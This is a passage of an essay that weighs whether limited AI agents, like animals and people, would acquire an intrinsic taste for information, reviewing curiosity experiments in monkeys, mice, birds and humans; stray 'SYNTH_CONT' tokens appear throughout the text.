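### Limited agents cannot calculate everything

Calculating the exact value of information is usually impossible in practice. The agent has to consider every possible answer and the best response to each, and for a long task it has to do this many steps ahead. With 10 actions at each step and 10 possible outcomes for each, a 10-step plan has 100^10, or 10^20, branches. A computer that checked a billion branches a second would need more than 3,000 years. For the patch of ground, the agent can't even list the possible answers.

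A limited agent therefore needs shortcuts, and a taste for surprise is one that takes little computation. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) explains why animals in particular would benefit from it. AlphaZero succeeded without this taste, but it saw the whole board, and its games averaged only 40 moves a side. Animals see a small part of the world at a time, and food and safety are rare among all the things they sense. Games with similar features are hard for programs without curiosity. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, was superhuman at chess and many Atari video games, but people easily beat it at games of long-range exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts, while agents with a built-in reward for surprise do well. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulations to study how a taste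 for novelty or information helps limited agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the calculation doesn't have to be exact. The textbook formula sums over specific answers, but they point out that a mind with the general concept of the value of information can estimate how likely a whole class of information is to be useful. The agent with records of 1,000 patches needed only one multiplication. Such estimates take little enough computation for a limited agent, and the agent doesn't have to love discovery to make them.

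A quick estimate of what information is worth can resemble a drive to gather it. Either would make an agent approach odd things without working out what it might gain from each. The two differ once the information stops being useful. If the next 1,000 patches are all empty, the estimated value of a look falls from 2 points to 1, and if the agent learns that somebody has already dug up everything of value, the estimate should fall to zero at once. An agent with a drive would still want to look. A trained network could fall anywhere between these two, with an estimate that changes so slowly that it looks like a drive for a long time. The difficulty of exact calculation is therefore a good reason to expect shortcuts in AI agents, but it gives little indication of how quickly those shortcuts will adjust.

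### The destination and the route

The argument from pawns and car doors concerns a finished superintelligence, which understands its own goals and can rewrite itself. The commenter who asked Soares "how do you get there?" was pointing to the long period before that. Training changes a limited network a little at a time and keeps whatever works at each stage, rather than selecting the best possible mind. Yudkowsky himself thinks that evolution, which also works in small steps, turned exploration from a means into an end in humans. So even if the most capable minds all calculate what information is worth, the agents that come before them may not.

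People who largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this objection. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, agrees with about 90% of their book, yet he expects designers to need a curiosity reward early in training. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he also stresses how much depends on the reward. If AlphaZero's designers had rewarded losing instead of winning, the same program would have become superhuman at losing. By the same reasoning, an AI that learned to care about a curiosity reward could become extremely efficient at satisfying its curiosity. Pressure towards efficiency would then improve how it gathers information without removing its drive to do so.

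One reply is that an AI can become capable without exploring much itself, as language models do when they are first trained on human writing. For other agents, the training method can provide the exploration through random actions, which Gwern says work surprisingly well. The reply is less convincing for the later stage in which language models practise long tasks with tools, because the model then chooses what to look up, and training rewards the choices that work out.

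Another reply is that any drive to gather information that an AI acquires would be temporary, because a sufficiently capable AI would notice the waste and remove it. But the AI would have to regard the drive as waste, and it could remove the drive only once it can inspect and change its own motives. Until then, the drive could keep affecting what it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares's better reason to expect improvement is that capable minds learn faster than evolution does. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt human curiosity to modern science. People were long satisfied with the idea that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts, and the far more useful mathematics that explains lightning often bores students. An AI could adjust its own investigations much faster. If it cares about information only as a means, its useless searches should become rarer as it grows more capable. But if it has come to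 value information as an end, greater capability would just help it find more.

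## Animals that give up food or water for information they cannot use

Experiments can test whether animals still seek information when they cannot use it. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys kept taking a mechanical puzzle apart without a food reward. In 1953 Robert Butler reported that monkeys in a closed box learned which of two coloured doors to push when the only reward was a short look at the room outside. These monkeys seem to have been curious, but a captive monkey has good reason to think that the room outside matters, since food and people come from there. The monkeys also did not have to give up anything else they wanted. Later experimenters offered animals information only about the food or water about to arrive, which the animals could do nothing to change.

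### Monkeys that want early news of a drink

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus monkeys on a task rewarded with water. In each trial, the monkey chose between two coloured targets on a screen by moving its eyes to one. A shape then appeared in the chosen colour. If the monkey had picked the informative colour, a cross meant a large drink (roughly 1 ml) and a wave pattern meant a small one (roughly 0.04 ml). If it had picked the other colour, the same shapes appeared at random, regardless of the drink's size. The water arrived about two seconds later. Both sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey chose.

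Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always. Knowing the size of the drink in advance might still have been slightly useful, because a monkey could tense its cheeks to swish a large drink around more pleasantly. So Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a version in which an extra cue, 1.5 seconds before the water, always showed the size. The monkeys could now prepare equally well after either choice, but they still chose to find out sooner. Both monkeys also switched to the newly informative colour when the experimenters swapped the colours' meanings, so a fondness for one colour can't explain their choices.

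*Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) reports that monkeys choosing between gambles for water reliably gave up some water to see early how a gamble had turned out. According to the University of Rochester, they accepted up to 25% less water.

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, tested what makes monkeys willing to give up more juice for early information. They offered four monkeys pairs of gambles for juice. Each gamble appeared as four bars whose heights showed the four amounts the monkey might get, and the pattern on the bars showed whether an early cue would reveal the result. One monkey would give up 0.048 ml of juice for the cue, or 16% of the average expected drink. All four would give up more juice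 for the cue when the amount they might get was more uncertain. The three monkeys tested with different timings also valued the cue more when it came further ahead of the juice. People playing a similar game for money behaved in much the same way.

The monkeys also wanted early news most when a lot of juice depended on it, rather than when it carried the most information by Shannon's measure. For example, the result of an even gamble between 0 and 10 units of juice carries 1 bit of information, and the payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 units. If a gamble instead pays 0 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 10 a quarter of the time, its result carries more information, 1.5 bits, but its payoffs are less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 units. With gambles of these two shapes, the monkeys valued early news of the even one more. News about gambles with a lot of juice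 at stake would also usually be the most useful to an animal that could act on it.

Every cue in these experiments was about the monkey's own next drink, so the monkeys' preference was narrower than curiosity in the everyday sense. Harlow's puzzles and Butler's view of the room offered something closer to general knowledge, but those experiments did not measure how much water or food a monkey would give up for it.

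### Information in the brain's reward system

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire a burst when an animal's prospects are better than it expected, and fire less when they are worse. Many neuroscientists think this signal teaches the brain which actions to repeat. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons while the monkeys did the colour task. The neurons responded to news of a large drink, as expected. They also became more active when only the informative target was offered and less active when only the uninformative one was, even though both led to the same amount of water. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the preference was stronger.

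Standard models of reward learning did not predict the monkeys' preference for early information. In these models, cues that announce a reward early make learning faster and more reliable, but obtaining the cues has no value of its own. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that an agent following one popular version would even avoid them. Something in the monkeys' brains must therefore add a value for information that the models lack. The models use algorithms that computer scientists developed for artificial agents, so an artificial agent that learns from reward won't necessarily share the monkeys' preference.

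An animal that trades water for information has to weigh the two against each other somewhere in its brain. Blanchard and colleagues studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to evaluate options, and found that a neuron's response to information did not predict its response to water. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found the combined value in the lateral habenula, a part of the brain that strongly influences dopamine neurons. The 375 neurons they recorded there in two monkeys fired less, on average, the more the monkey valued an offer. The juice, the information and its timing all contributed to that value.

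Bromberg-Martin and colleagues then stimulated the habenula with a weak electric current. When they did this while a monkey was looking at the second of two offers, it became less likely to choose that offer. The effect was as large as taking away 0.164 ml of juice in one monkey and 0.036 ml in the other. Stimulation during the first offer made no clear difference. The habenula therefore influences these choices, but the current lowered the value of the offer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the information contributed.

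The recordings are good evidence that the monkey brain treats the prospect of information as a kind of reward, but they don't settle why. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes another possibility, that animals enjoy looking forward to a drink they know is coming and dread going without. If an informative cue boosts that feeling, dopamine neurons would respond to the cue in the same way, and the information itself would have no value to the animal.

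### Mice that pay in water

Mice make a similar choice. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, where a smell signaled whether to go to the left or right port. Each side gave water on a quarter of the trials, after a ten-second wait. On the informative side, one smell meant that water was coming and another meant that it wasn't. On the other side, two different smells gave no information about whether water was coming. The mice took five to eight weeks to learn this. A third smell at the central port then let them choose either side.

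In this early version of the study, the mice chose the informative side 68% of the time. Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, reports 78% for the final version, published in July 2026. On the informative side, the mice waited for the smell before licking the water spout, while on the other side they started at once, so they had evidently learned which side gave information. They kept choosing the informative side when it gave less water, as long as the difference was no more than 4 to 6 microlitres. Bussell and colleagues say this is more than half the water a mouse could expect from a trial.

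The experimenters also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, where about 20% of neurons behaved differently when the mice expected information, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*. Partly overlapping groups of neurons responded to the prospect of information and of water, which roughly matches the separation in monkeys.

The mice may have had a use for the information, which weakens the behavioural result. When the smell signalled that no water was coming, they nearly always left the port, whereas on the uninformative side they tended to stay. Leaving didn't get them any more water, but it spared them a pointless wait. Bussell and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often mice left and how strongly they preferred information. But if nearly every mouse left on nearly every such trial, leaving rates varied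 little, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

### Birds that choose the option with less food

Pigeons make the most striking sacrifices. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes the usual experiment. If the pigeon pecks one key, then 20% of the time a red light comes on for ten seconds and food follows, and 80% of the time a blue light comes on and no food follows. If it pecks the other key, it sees a green or a yellow light, and food follows half the time after either. Over 100 choices, a pigeon that always pecks the informative key gets food 20 times, which is 60% less than the 50 times it would get food by always pecking the other key. Pecking at random would bring food 35 times.

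Pigeons nevertheless choose the informative key. In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, every bird eventually chose the option with less food more than 70% of the time. The signals cause this preference. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* compared choices with and without signals that revealed the outcome. Without the signals, the birds generally chose the option with more food and collected an average of 91.5 rewards over the last five sessions, compared with 51.2 when the signals were present.

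Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, repeated the 20% against 50% experiment with wild-caught starlings. By the end of the initial training, the six birds in the analysis chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. Their choices didn't change when the experimenters lowered that option's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%, although at 10% the birds were losing 80% of the available food. At 5% the birds varied more, choosing the informative option about 75% of the time on average. They all turned away from it only when it never gave food.

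The starlings preferred the poorer option even though they had learned the odds that each coloured light signalled. When the experimenters let them choose directly between the lights, they preferred the light that meant certain food to the lights that meant an even chance of food, and preferred those to the light that meant no food. The starlings did up to 420 trials a day, and their preference for the poorer option rose over the first ten days. If this preference comes from a rough estimate of how useful information is, the starlings did not correct that estimate over several thousand trials in which the information was useless.

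### Whether the birds want information, good news or a way out

The simplest explanation is that resolving uncertainty is rewarding in itself. Ajuwon and colleagues describe this as an analogue of human curiosity. If so, pigeons and starlings give up food for knowledge, as the monkeys gave up water.

A rival explanation is that the pigeon is attracted to the red light itself and doesn't want information. The red light always comes before food, and a cue that reliably comes before food becomes attractive in its own right. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer. If the red light attracts the bird strongly and the blue light barely puts it off, the bird will choose the key that sometimes produces the red light, and won't care much how rarely it does so. *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) discusses one version of this explanation,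 the signal-for-good-news model.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in the wild, a predator that sees its prey vanish down a hole gives up the chase and looks elsewhere, so the bad news saves it time. In the laboratory, a starling that gets bad news still has to wait out the ten seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that birds ignore this wait when they compare the options, because in the wild they would never have to sit through it.

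In 100 choices, the uninformative option gives food 50 times for 1,000 seconds of waiting, or once every 20 seconds. The informative option gives food only 20 times. But if the 80 waits after bad news don't count, those 20 rewards took 200 seconds, or 10 seconds each, so the option with less food looks twice as good. When its chance of food falls to 10%, the bird gets 10 rewards for 100 seconds of counted waiting, which is the same rate. This would explain why the starlings hardly reacted as the chance of food fell.

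However, this calculation leaves out the time it takes to find the next opportunity. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that birds leave it out too, since it is the same for both options, but a wild bird still has to spend it. The starlings waited 25 seconds between trials. Suppose a wild bird searched that long before each chase and could abandon the hopeless chases at once. A hundred chases after the informative prey would then yield 20 meals in 2,700 seconds, or one every 135 seconds, and a hundred after the other prey would yield 50 meals in 3,500 seconds, or one every 70 seconds. With these odds, the starlings' preference would get a wild bird food faster only if it found its next prey within about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that wild starlings mostly meet prey one at a time and seldom have to choose between two. If so, a rule that leads them to choose badly in such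 cases might do them little harm, but that would not show that the preference itself is beneficial.

The foraging rule predicts surprisingly well how much water mice give up for information. In that part of the experiment, both ports gave water half the time. If a mouse ignores the waits after bad news, the informative port should seem twice as good, and the mouse should accept about half as much water there. The mice gave up a little over half of their expected water. This match may be a coincidence, but the mice could leave after bad news, as the rule assumes.

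### Which experiments tell these explanations apart

The first starling experiment changed the odds, which doesn't separate the foraging rule from the pull of good news. A light that always means food should be worth about twice as much as one that means food half the time, so under both explanations the informative option should seem twice as good to the birds, whatever its odds. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three groups of six starlings, though one group lost a bird to illness.

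One group never saw the light that signaled food. When a choice was going to produce food, the key went dark and the food arrived ten seconds later, while the light that signaled no food appeared as before. If the birds had been choosing the informative option to see a bright light that meant food, they should now have chosen the option with more food. They did at first, but after a few sessions they switched, and they ended up choosing the informative option 97.7% of the time, about as often as the birds that saw both lights. This is evidence against the light itself being the attraction, but good news may still have attracted them, because they could have learned that a dark key meant food and come to like that instead.

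For another group, the informative option gave its information only at the end of the ten seconds. These birds chose it less than 1% of the time, and so got nearly all the food they could. Starlings evidently won't give up food for information that arrives at the last moment, though they will for early information. This is evidence against any explanation on which they just like a predictable outcome when they go to collect their food. It doesn't decide between the three main explanations, because late information doesn't shorten the uncertainty, give the birds time to enjoy a good light or save them any waiting. The mice also lost their preference when the experimenters cut the ten-second delay to between one and four seconds.

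The length of the wait may also explain some of the conflicting results in rats. In 2015 Trujano and Orduña reported that rats on the pigeons' task learned to choose the option with more food. In 2019 Cunningham and Shahan found that rats do choose the informative option with less food if the delay before food is long enough. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reports that rats will give up 20% or more of the food, while pigeons and starlings will give up as much as 80%. A longer delay gives early information more time to affect the animal, but that alone doesn't explain why the birds give up so much more than rats.

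The same paper's experiment tested the effects of good news and information separately in rats, with equal amounts of food on both sides. The rats came to prefer the informative side whether sounds announced both outcomes, only food, or only its absence. They took longest when a sound announced only the absence of food, so good news seems to contribute to the preference. But the preference did not depend on hearing a signal for food, and the paper concludes that the pull of good news and the reduction of uncertainty may both be involved.

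*Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that some pigeons prefer a 50% chance of food, with signals showing whether it will come, to food every time. A pigeon that merely disliked uncertainty would choose the certain food. The foraging rule predicts no preference, because it counts only 500 seconds of waiting for the gamble's 50 rewards, which is the same rate as 100 rewards in 1,000 seconds. A pigeon that picks the gamble must therefore get something extra from it, perhaps the pleasure of finding out or of seeing a light that signals food after a moment of doubt.

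The best evidence that information has a value apart from good news comes from monkeys. An animal that gives extra weight to good outcomes should enjoy gambling, because every gamble offers a chance of a large drink. If the same weighting explained why it seeks information, its liking for information and its liking for risk should go together. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had one monkey that was neutral about risk overall but leaned towards it in some sessions and away from it in others. In all of these sessions, it gave up more for information when the drink was more uncertain. People in the parallel experiment mostly avoided risk, and they too valued information more when it was about uncertain rewards. The monkeys may still have enjoyed anticipating a drink, but a simple attraction to cues that signal good news is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

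The foraging explanation is harder to classify because it could describe either a mistake or a motive. If a starling leaves the time after bad news out of its calculations, it expects the informative option to yield more food per second, so we cannot use its losses to judge how much it values information. But evolution might have given starlings a liking for early news because such news so often let their ancestors leave a hopeless chase. In that case the birds do want the information, and foraging explains why. Starlings' choices fit both versions equally well, so the bird that gives up 80% of its food is not necessarily more curious than the monkey that gives up 16% of its juice.

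## People who pay for useless information, and people who avoid it

Experimenters can tell people, but not starlings, that a piece of information will be useless to them. People may not believe it, but telling them leaves much less doubt about what they expect to gain. People are also curious about things that mean nothing to other animals, such as the secret of a magic trick, so experiments on them can cover more than information about whether food is coming.

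### Paying to know sooner

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted the animals' task for staff and students of the University of Melbourne. In each round, a participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents and waited 18 seconds for the result. During the wait, the participant watched one of two sets of five cards turn over one by one. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were random. The experimenters told participants that the choice of cards did not affect the results, which were already fixed.

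The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted from the prize after a win. Losers paid nothing, so a price of 5 cents averaged 2.5 cents, a quarter of the 10 cents that a round was worth. The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds. The cards were free in a quarter of the rounds, so people must have chosen them in at least about a quarter of the rounds that had a price. They chose them less often as the price rose, and this effect was large (partial η² = 0.63). Altogether they gave up 2.9% of their possible winnings, or about 30 cents in an hour.

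Bennett and colleagues found that people bought information more often than never at each price. This is weak evidence, because a few accidental purchases would produce the same result. Their comparison of two models is better evidence. In the first model, people valued information only for its use and sometimes chose at random. In the second, they also disliked staying uncertain, each to a different degree. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 people better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. People also kept buying at about the same rate through all seven blocks of the experiment. If they had been buying information to learn how the game worked, they should have stopped once they knew.

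Thirty cents is a small amount, and watching cards for an hour is dull, so some participants may have paid to make the wait more interesting. To keep everyone watching, the experimenters sometimes turned over a card with a white X and fined anyone who failed to press a key in time. People caught the X about equally often in both sets, which makes boredom a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

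People will accept discomfort, as well as lose money, to get useless information. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants could endure pain to learn at once how a coin-flip lottery had turned out. They wanted the information less when the pain was stronger, but they accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* (2024) mentions another experiment in which people made a physical effort to get similar information.

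### Risking a shock to find out

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, studied curiosity about something with no prize attached. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes one of their experiments, in which 54 students came to a laboratory and saw pens that could give an electric shock, supposedly left over from earlier research. According to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, participants clicked 42% of the pens when they didn't know what would happen and only 14% when they did. A wish for shocks or for something to do doesn't explain this difference, because people could have clicked the pens they knew about just as easily.

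The clicking didn't make them happier. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced an uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who faced none. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, compare such curiosity to the pull of other rewards, which can make people want something without expecting much good from it. ZME Science concludes from the same research that predicting the consequences of a choice might dampen curiosity.

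In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020), participants decided whether to risk an electric shock to learn how a magic trick was done. They watched a film of the trick, rated how much they wanted to know the solution, and then saw a wheel of fortune that showed their chance of winning, from about one in six to five in six. If they gambled, they might see the solution after the experiment if they won, but could expect a shock if they lost. They wore the electrodes throughout and had already felt a sample shock. In other trials the prize was food, and participants had come hungry.

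The 32 people in the first experiment gambled less when a shock was more likely and more when they were more curious. In the trials with magic tricks, a one-unit increase in curiosity, on the scale used in the analysis, multiplied the odds of gambling by 3.2. That would raise a 50% chance of gambling to about 76%.

To test whether curiosity had made people too optimistic about the wheel, Lau and colleagues asked 29 more people to estimate their chance of winning before they chose. Curiosity again predicted their choices, but a model in which curiosity had no effect on optimism fitted the estimates more than 100 times better than one in which it did. Another 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, was more active when they accepted a gamble,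 whether for knowledge or for food.

It is harder to be sure that this knowledge was useless, since a trivia answer may win a quiz and a magician's secret makes a good story. As Ajuwon and colleagues point out, people can store information with no immediate use and recall it later. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking* (2022), which studied people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that much apparently idle curiosity follows a rough estimate of what the answer is worth to the person. But it also found that motivated people sought more information on every subject, even those unrelated to their motive. A pressing worry would give a calculating agent no reason to look up more facts about other subjects. The lottery experiments are better at ruling out hidden uses, while the magic tricks and trivia are closer to what most people mean by curiosity.

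### When information is partly useful

Outside the laboratory, information is often both useful and appealing in itself. Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, measured how the two combine. They offered 37 people gambles such as an even chance of winning $9 or losing $6. Participants could buy information about which result was more likely and then reconsider whether to play. Depending on the trial, this information would put the chance of the more likely result at 2/3, 5/6 or 1.

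Without information, a person who cares only about average winnings accepts the gamble, which is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = $1.50. With perfect information, they play only when they are certain to win and average $4.50, so the information is worth $3. If the information is right 5/6 of the time, the gamble is worth $6.50 after favourable news, and the person declines it after unfavourable news because they would lose money on average. That information is worth 0.5 × 6.50 − 1.50 = $1.75. Information that is right 2/3 of the time is worth 50 cents. At a price of $2, this person should buy the perfect information but neither of the less accurate kinds.

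The participants were fairly good at judging what information was worth. Kobayashi and Hsu calculated the value of the information in each case, allowing for attitudes to risk, and compared it with how often people bought it. The rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 means the two rankings matched exactly. But people bought more information than its calculated value justified, especially when the gamble was good.

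In Kobayashi and Hsu's task, the excess depended on how pleasant the news was likely to be, so it doesn't look like a fixed taste for knowing. Their model's predictions didn't improve when they added a constant bonus for information, like the k points of satisfaction in the earlier coin example, or a bonus that grew with the amount of uncertainty removed. When the model instead allowed people to enjoy anticipating good outcomes, the correlation rose to 0.87. Kobayashi and Hsu think a general bonus might still matter in changing surroundings where people explore for a long time.

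### Paying to stay ignorant

If people enjoy good news in advance, they may also want to avoid bad news. Tali Sharot and colleagues at University College London found that people will pay to learn about a good event in advance and to remain ignorant of a bad one, according to Neuroscience News' *How Your Brain Decides Between Knowledge and Ignorance*. In 2022, Russell Golman and colleagues likewise found that people were more inclined to seek information when they expected to like what they would learn.

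Outside the narrow exceptions to Good's theorem, neither a calculating agent nor a purely curious one would pay to avoid information. Someone who pays to avoid bad news must dislike something about knowing it, most obviously the dread. Dread can even outweigh a serious practical benefit, as in Kobayashi and Hsu's example of people who would rather not know the result of a cancer test. Their experiment couldn't measure dread well, because participants could refuse an unattractive gamble.

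But people don't always avoid bad news. Bennett and colleagues mention an experiment in which people preferred to learn early rather than late about an electric shock they could not escape. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020), people chose to look at pictures of death, violence or harm. Choosing them activated some of the same brain regions as ordinary curiosity and rewards such as money, though the researchers warn that activity in these regions doesn't prove that the choice was rewarding.

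People also ask how things would have gone if they had chosen differently, even when the answer is likely to cause regret. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied this urge by scanning people's brains while they played a version of a well-known balloon game. In the usual game, each pump of the balloon adds to the player's money, but the player loses that money if the balloon bursts. A player who stops early may want to know how much further the balloon would have gone. That information comes too late to help with that balloon, though the player might hope it will help with the next one.

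The value people place on information depends on its content, but they don't simply seek good news and avoid bad news. *Curiosity or savouring* (2021) reports that information-seeking depends on both how uncertain the answer is and how pleasant it is likely to be. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (2021) separates the same two influences and finds that people differ widely in how strongly each affects them.

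### Four explanations and their predictions

In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus described how a person could prefer uncertainty to end early, whatever the reason. Suppose a lottery pays 10 or 0 next week with equal chances, and the person can learn the result today or wait until then. The function v(x) gives the value of having an expected payoff of x after any news today. Learning the result today changes the expected payoff to 10 or 0, so the value of early news is half of v(10) plus half of v(0). Waiting leaves the expected payoff at 5, which has a value of v(5).

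If v is a straight line, early news and waiting are worth the same, so the person doesn't care when the news comes. If v(x) = x²/10, early news is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and waiting is worth 2.5, so the person wants to know now. If v(x) = √(10x), early news is still worth 5 but waiting is worth about 7.1, so the person prefers to wait. The theory permits either preference but doesn't specify what feeling produces it. Kobayashi and Hsu used the same mathematics to represent pleasure in anticipation.

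In George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory, curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and the gap bothers them until they fill it. This fits people's curiosity about trivia questions and unexplained magic tricks well. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that people will want an answer whether the news is good or bad. Golman and Loewenstein later added that learning something draws attention to it, so people may want to avoid information about painful subjects.

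Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which people who want to reduce uncertainty can choose differently from people who want to look forward to a prize. Each participant received two random prizes but could learn the value of only one in advance. Suppose one prize lies between 100 and 300 points and the other between 290 and 310. Someone who wants to know the total should ask about the first prize, because the second varies so little. But a person who wants to look forward to a big prize may ask about the second, since it is larger on average. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under Kreps and Porteus's theory, only the uncertainty should affect the choice.

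On average, the 257 participants preferred to ask about the more uncertain prize (effect size r = 0.74) and also about the larger one (r = 0.72). About half showed both preferences. Another 18% responded only to the size of the prize, and 17% wanted only to reduce their uncertainty. When the lotteries brought losses instead of prizes, 140 of the participants tended to ask about the more uncertain loss and the smaller one. In both versions, many people wanted to reduce their uncertainty but preferred the more pleasant information.

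A different explanation is that curious agents seek learning progress, meaning they want to get better at understanding or predicting things. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gives the example of a television that shows only white noise. Every frame is new and contains a lot of information in Shannon's sense, but nobody watches for long because there is no pattern to learn. A dark room is boring too, because there is nothing left to learn.

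This explains much everyday curiosity, but it predicts that participants in the lottery experiments would have no interest in the results. The result of one fair lottery doesn't help predict the next, yet Bennett's participants still wanted to know the results after seven blocks. Learning how a magic trick works improves a person's understanding, so Lau's participants may have been curious in a way that Bennett's were not. *The Curious U* (2025), a review of how curiosity depends on what a person already knows, notes that some motives for seeking useless information can compete with learning as much as possible.

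### How anticipation can look like a desire to know

Pleasure in anticipation can make someone pay for useless information even if they have no general desire for knowledge. Suppose a woman has an even chance of winning a holiday and will learn the result in a month. If she knew now that she had won, she would get 4 points of pleasure from looking forward to the holiday during that month. If she knew she had lost, she would get none. While she is unsure, she gets only 1 point, because she can't enjoy planning a holiday she may not have. Hearing now would give her 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 points on average, so she should give up as much as 1 point to find out early.

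Now suppose she has an even chance of needing a painful operation in a month, and nothing she does can change this. If dread works in the same way, the month is worth −4 points if she knows the operation is coming, 0 if she knows it isn't and −1 if she remains unsure. Finding out early makes the month worth −2 points on average, so she should give up as much as 1 point to avoid the news. She would pay nothing to learn whether a stranger had won a holiday. But an experimenter who offered her only news about her own holiday would see her pay for information she couldn't use and might conclude that she valued knowledge for its own sake.

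The example works only because certainty more than doubles her pleasure. If an even chance gave her 2 points, exactly half the pleasure of a sure holiday, early news would be worth nothing extra. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, suggest a reason why certainty might add so much. In their model, a person looks forward more and more to a reward R as it approaches. If the reward comes at time T, the anticipation at an earlier time t is R × e^(−ν(T − t)), where ν sets how steeply it rises. Unexpected news then increases the weight of this anticipation in the person's choices:

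η = η₀ + c|δ|

Here η₀ is the ordinary weight, δ is how much better or worse the news is than the person expected, and c is the strength of the boost. If c is zero, early news about a 50% chance of a reward adds nothing on average, because being certain of the reward half the time is worth as much as half-expecting it every time. The boost makes early news attractive when savouring is stronger than dread. A longer wait makes it more attractive by giving the person more time to look forward to the reward, at least until impatience outweighs the pleasure.

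Iigaya and colleagues tested whether the length of the wait for a reward affected 14 heterosexual men's preference for early news about it. The rewards were erotic pictures, which the men could enjoy at once, unlike money. The men chose between learning immediately whether a picture was coming and not knowing until the wait was over. The chance of a picture was 50% whichever they chose. They had no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but they preferred to know when it was 20 or 40 seconds. In a second experiment, 31 men saw the length of each wait in advance and chose between "Find out now" and "Keep it secret". They again preferred early news only for the waits of 20 and 40 seconds. Nobody had to give up anything for the news, so these experiments don't measure how much people would sacrifice to get it.

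The second experiment by Bennett and colleagues fits this model less well. Another 40 people played the card game with cards that turned over every one, three or five seconds. Slower cards left more time to savour a win once it was certain, but people chose the informative cards slightly less often when the cards were slow (partial η² = 0.08). Slower cards also delayed the news itself, and Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount later news as they discount later money. The effect was small, so it is weak evidence against savouring, but it does suggest that people don't want early news only because they can enjoy it for longer.

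### How far people value knowing itself

Someone who wants news only because they enjoy looking forward to a prize is using information as a means to that pleasure, so this isn't an intrinsic drive for information. The clearer evidence for such a drive comes from people who want an answer whether or not it is pleasant, including those who tried to reduce their uncertainty about losses and those who risked shocks to learn how a trick was done.

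These people may also be using information as a means, to relieve the discomfort of not knowing. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this discomfort from a positive desire for information, because the same equations describe both. But an urge to relieve discomfort can still be a drive, as hunger is a drive to eat. A dislike of uncertainty will also lead a person to seek information much more generally than a desire to savour good news will, because any reliable answer relieves uncertainty.

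This motive seems reasonably stable. Among the people who played Kobayashi's game with both gains and losses, those who most wanted to reduce uncertainty about gains usually wanted to reduce it about losses too (a rank correlation of 0.65). *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (2023) reports that stress has little effect on people's demand for useless information. *Metacognition of curiosity* finds that people underestimate how tempting useless information will be.

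The motive is also limited. When 90 of Kobayashi's participants could give up points for early news, they typically gave up only a few. Bennett's participants bought less as the price rose, and people in the pain experiment wanted less information when it hurt more. The games were short and the stakes small, so we can't infer what someone might sacrifice for an answer that mattered deeply. But the results show that people can value information for its own sake and still weigh it against other things they want.

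Most people seem to place some intrinsic value on information, but how much depends on the subject, the price and how they expect the answer to make them feel. For example, the same person may check the score every few minutes while their team is winning but leave a letter from the bank unopened for a week.

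## Why a built-in taste for information can help a limited agent

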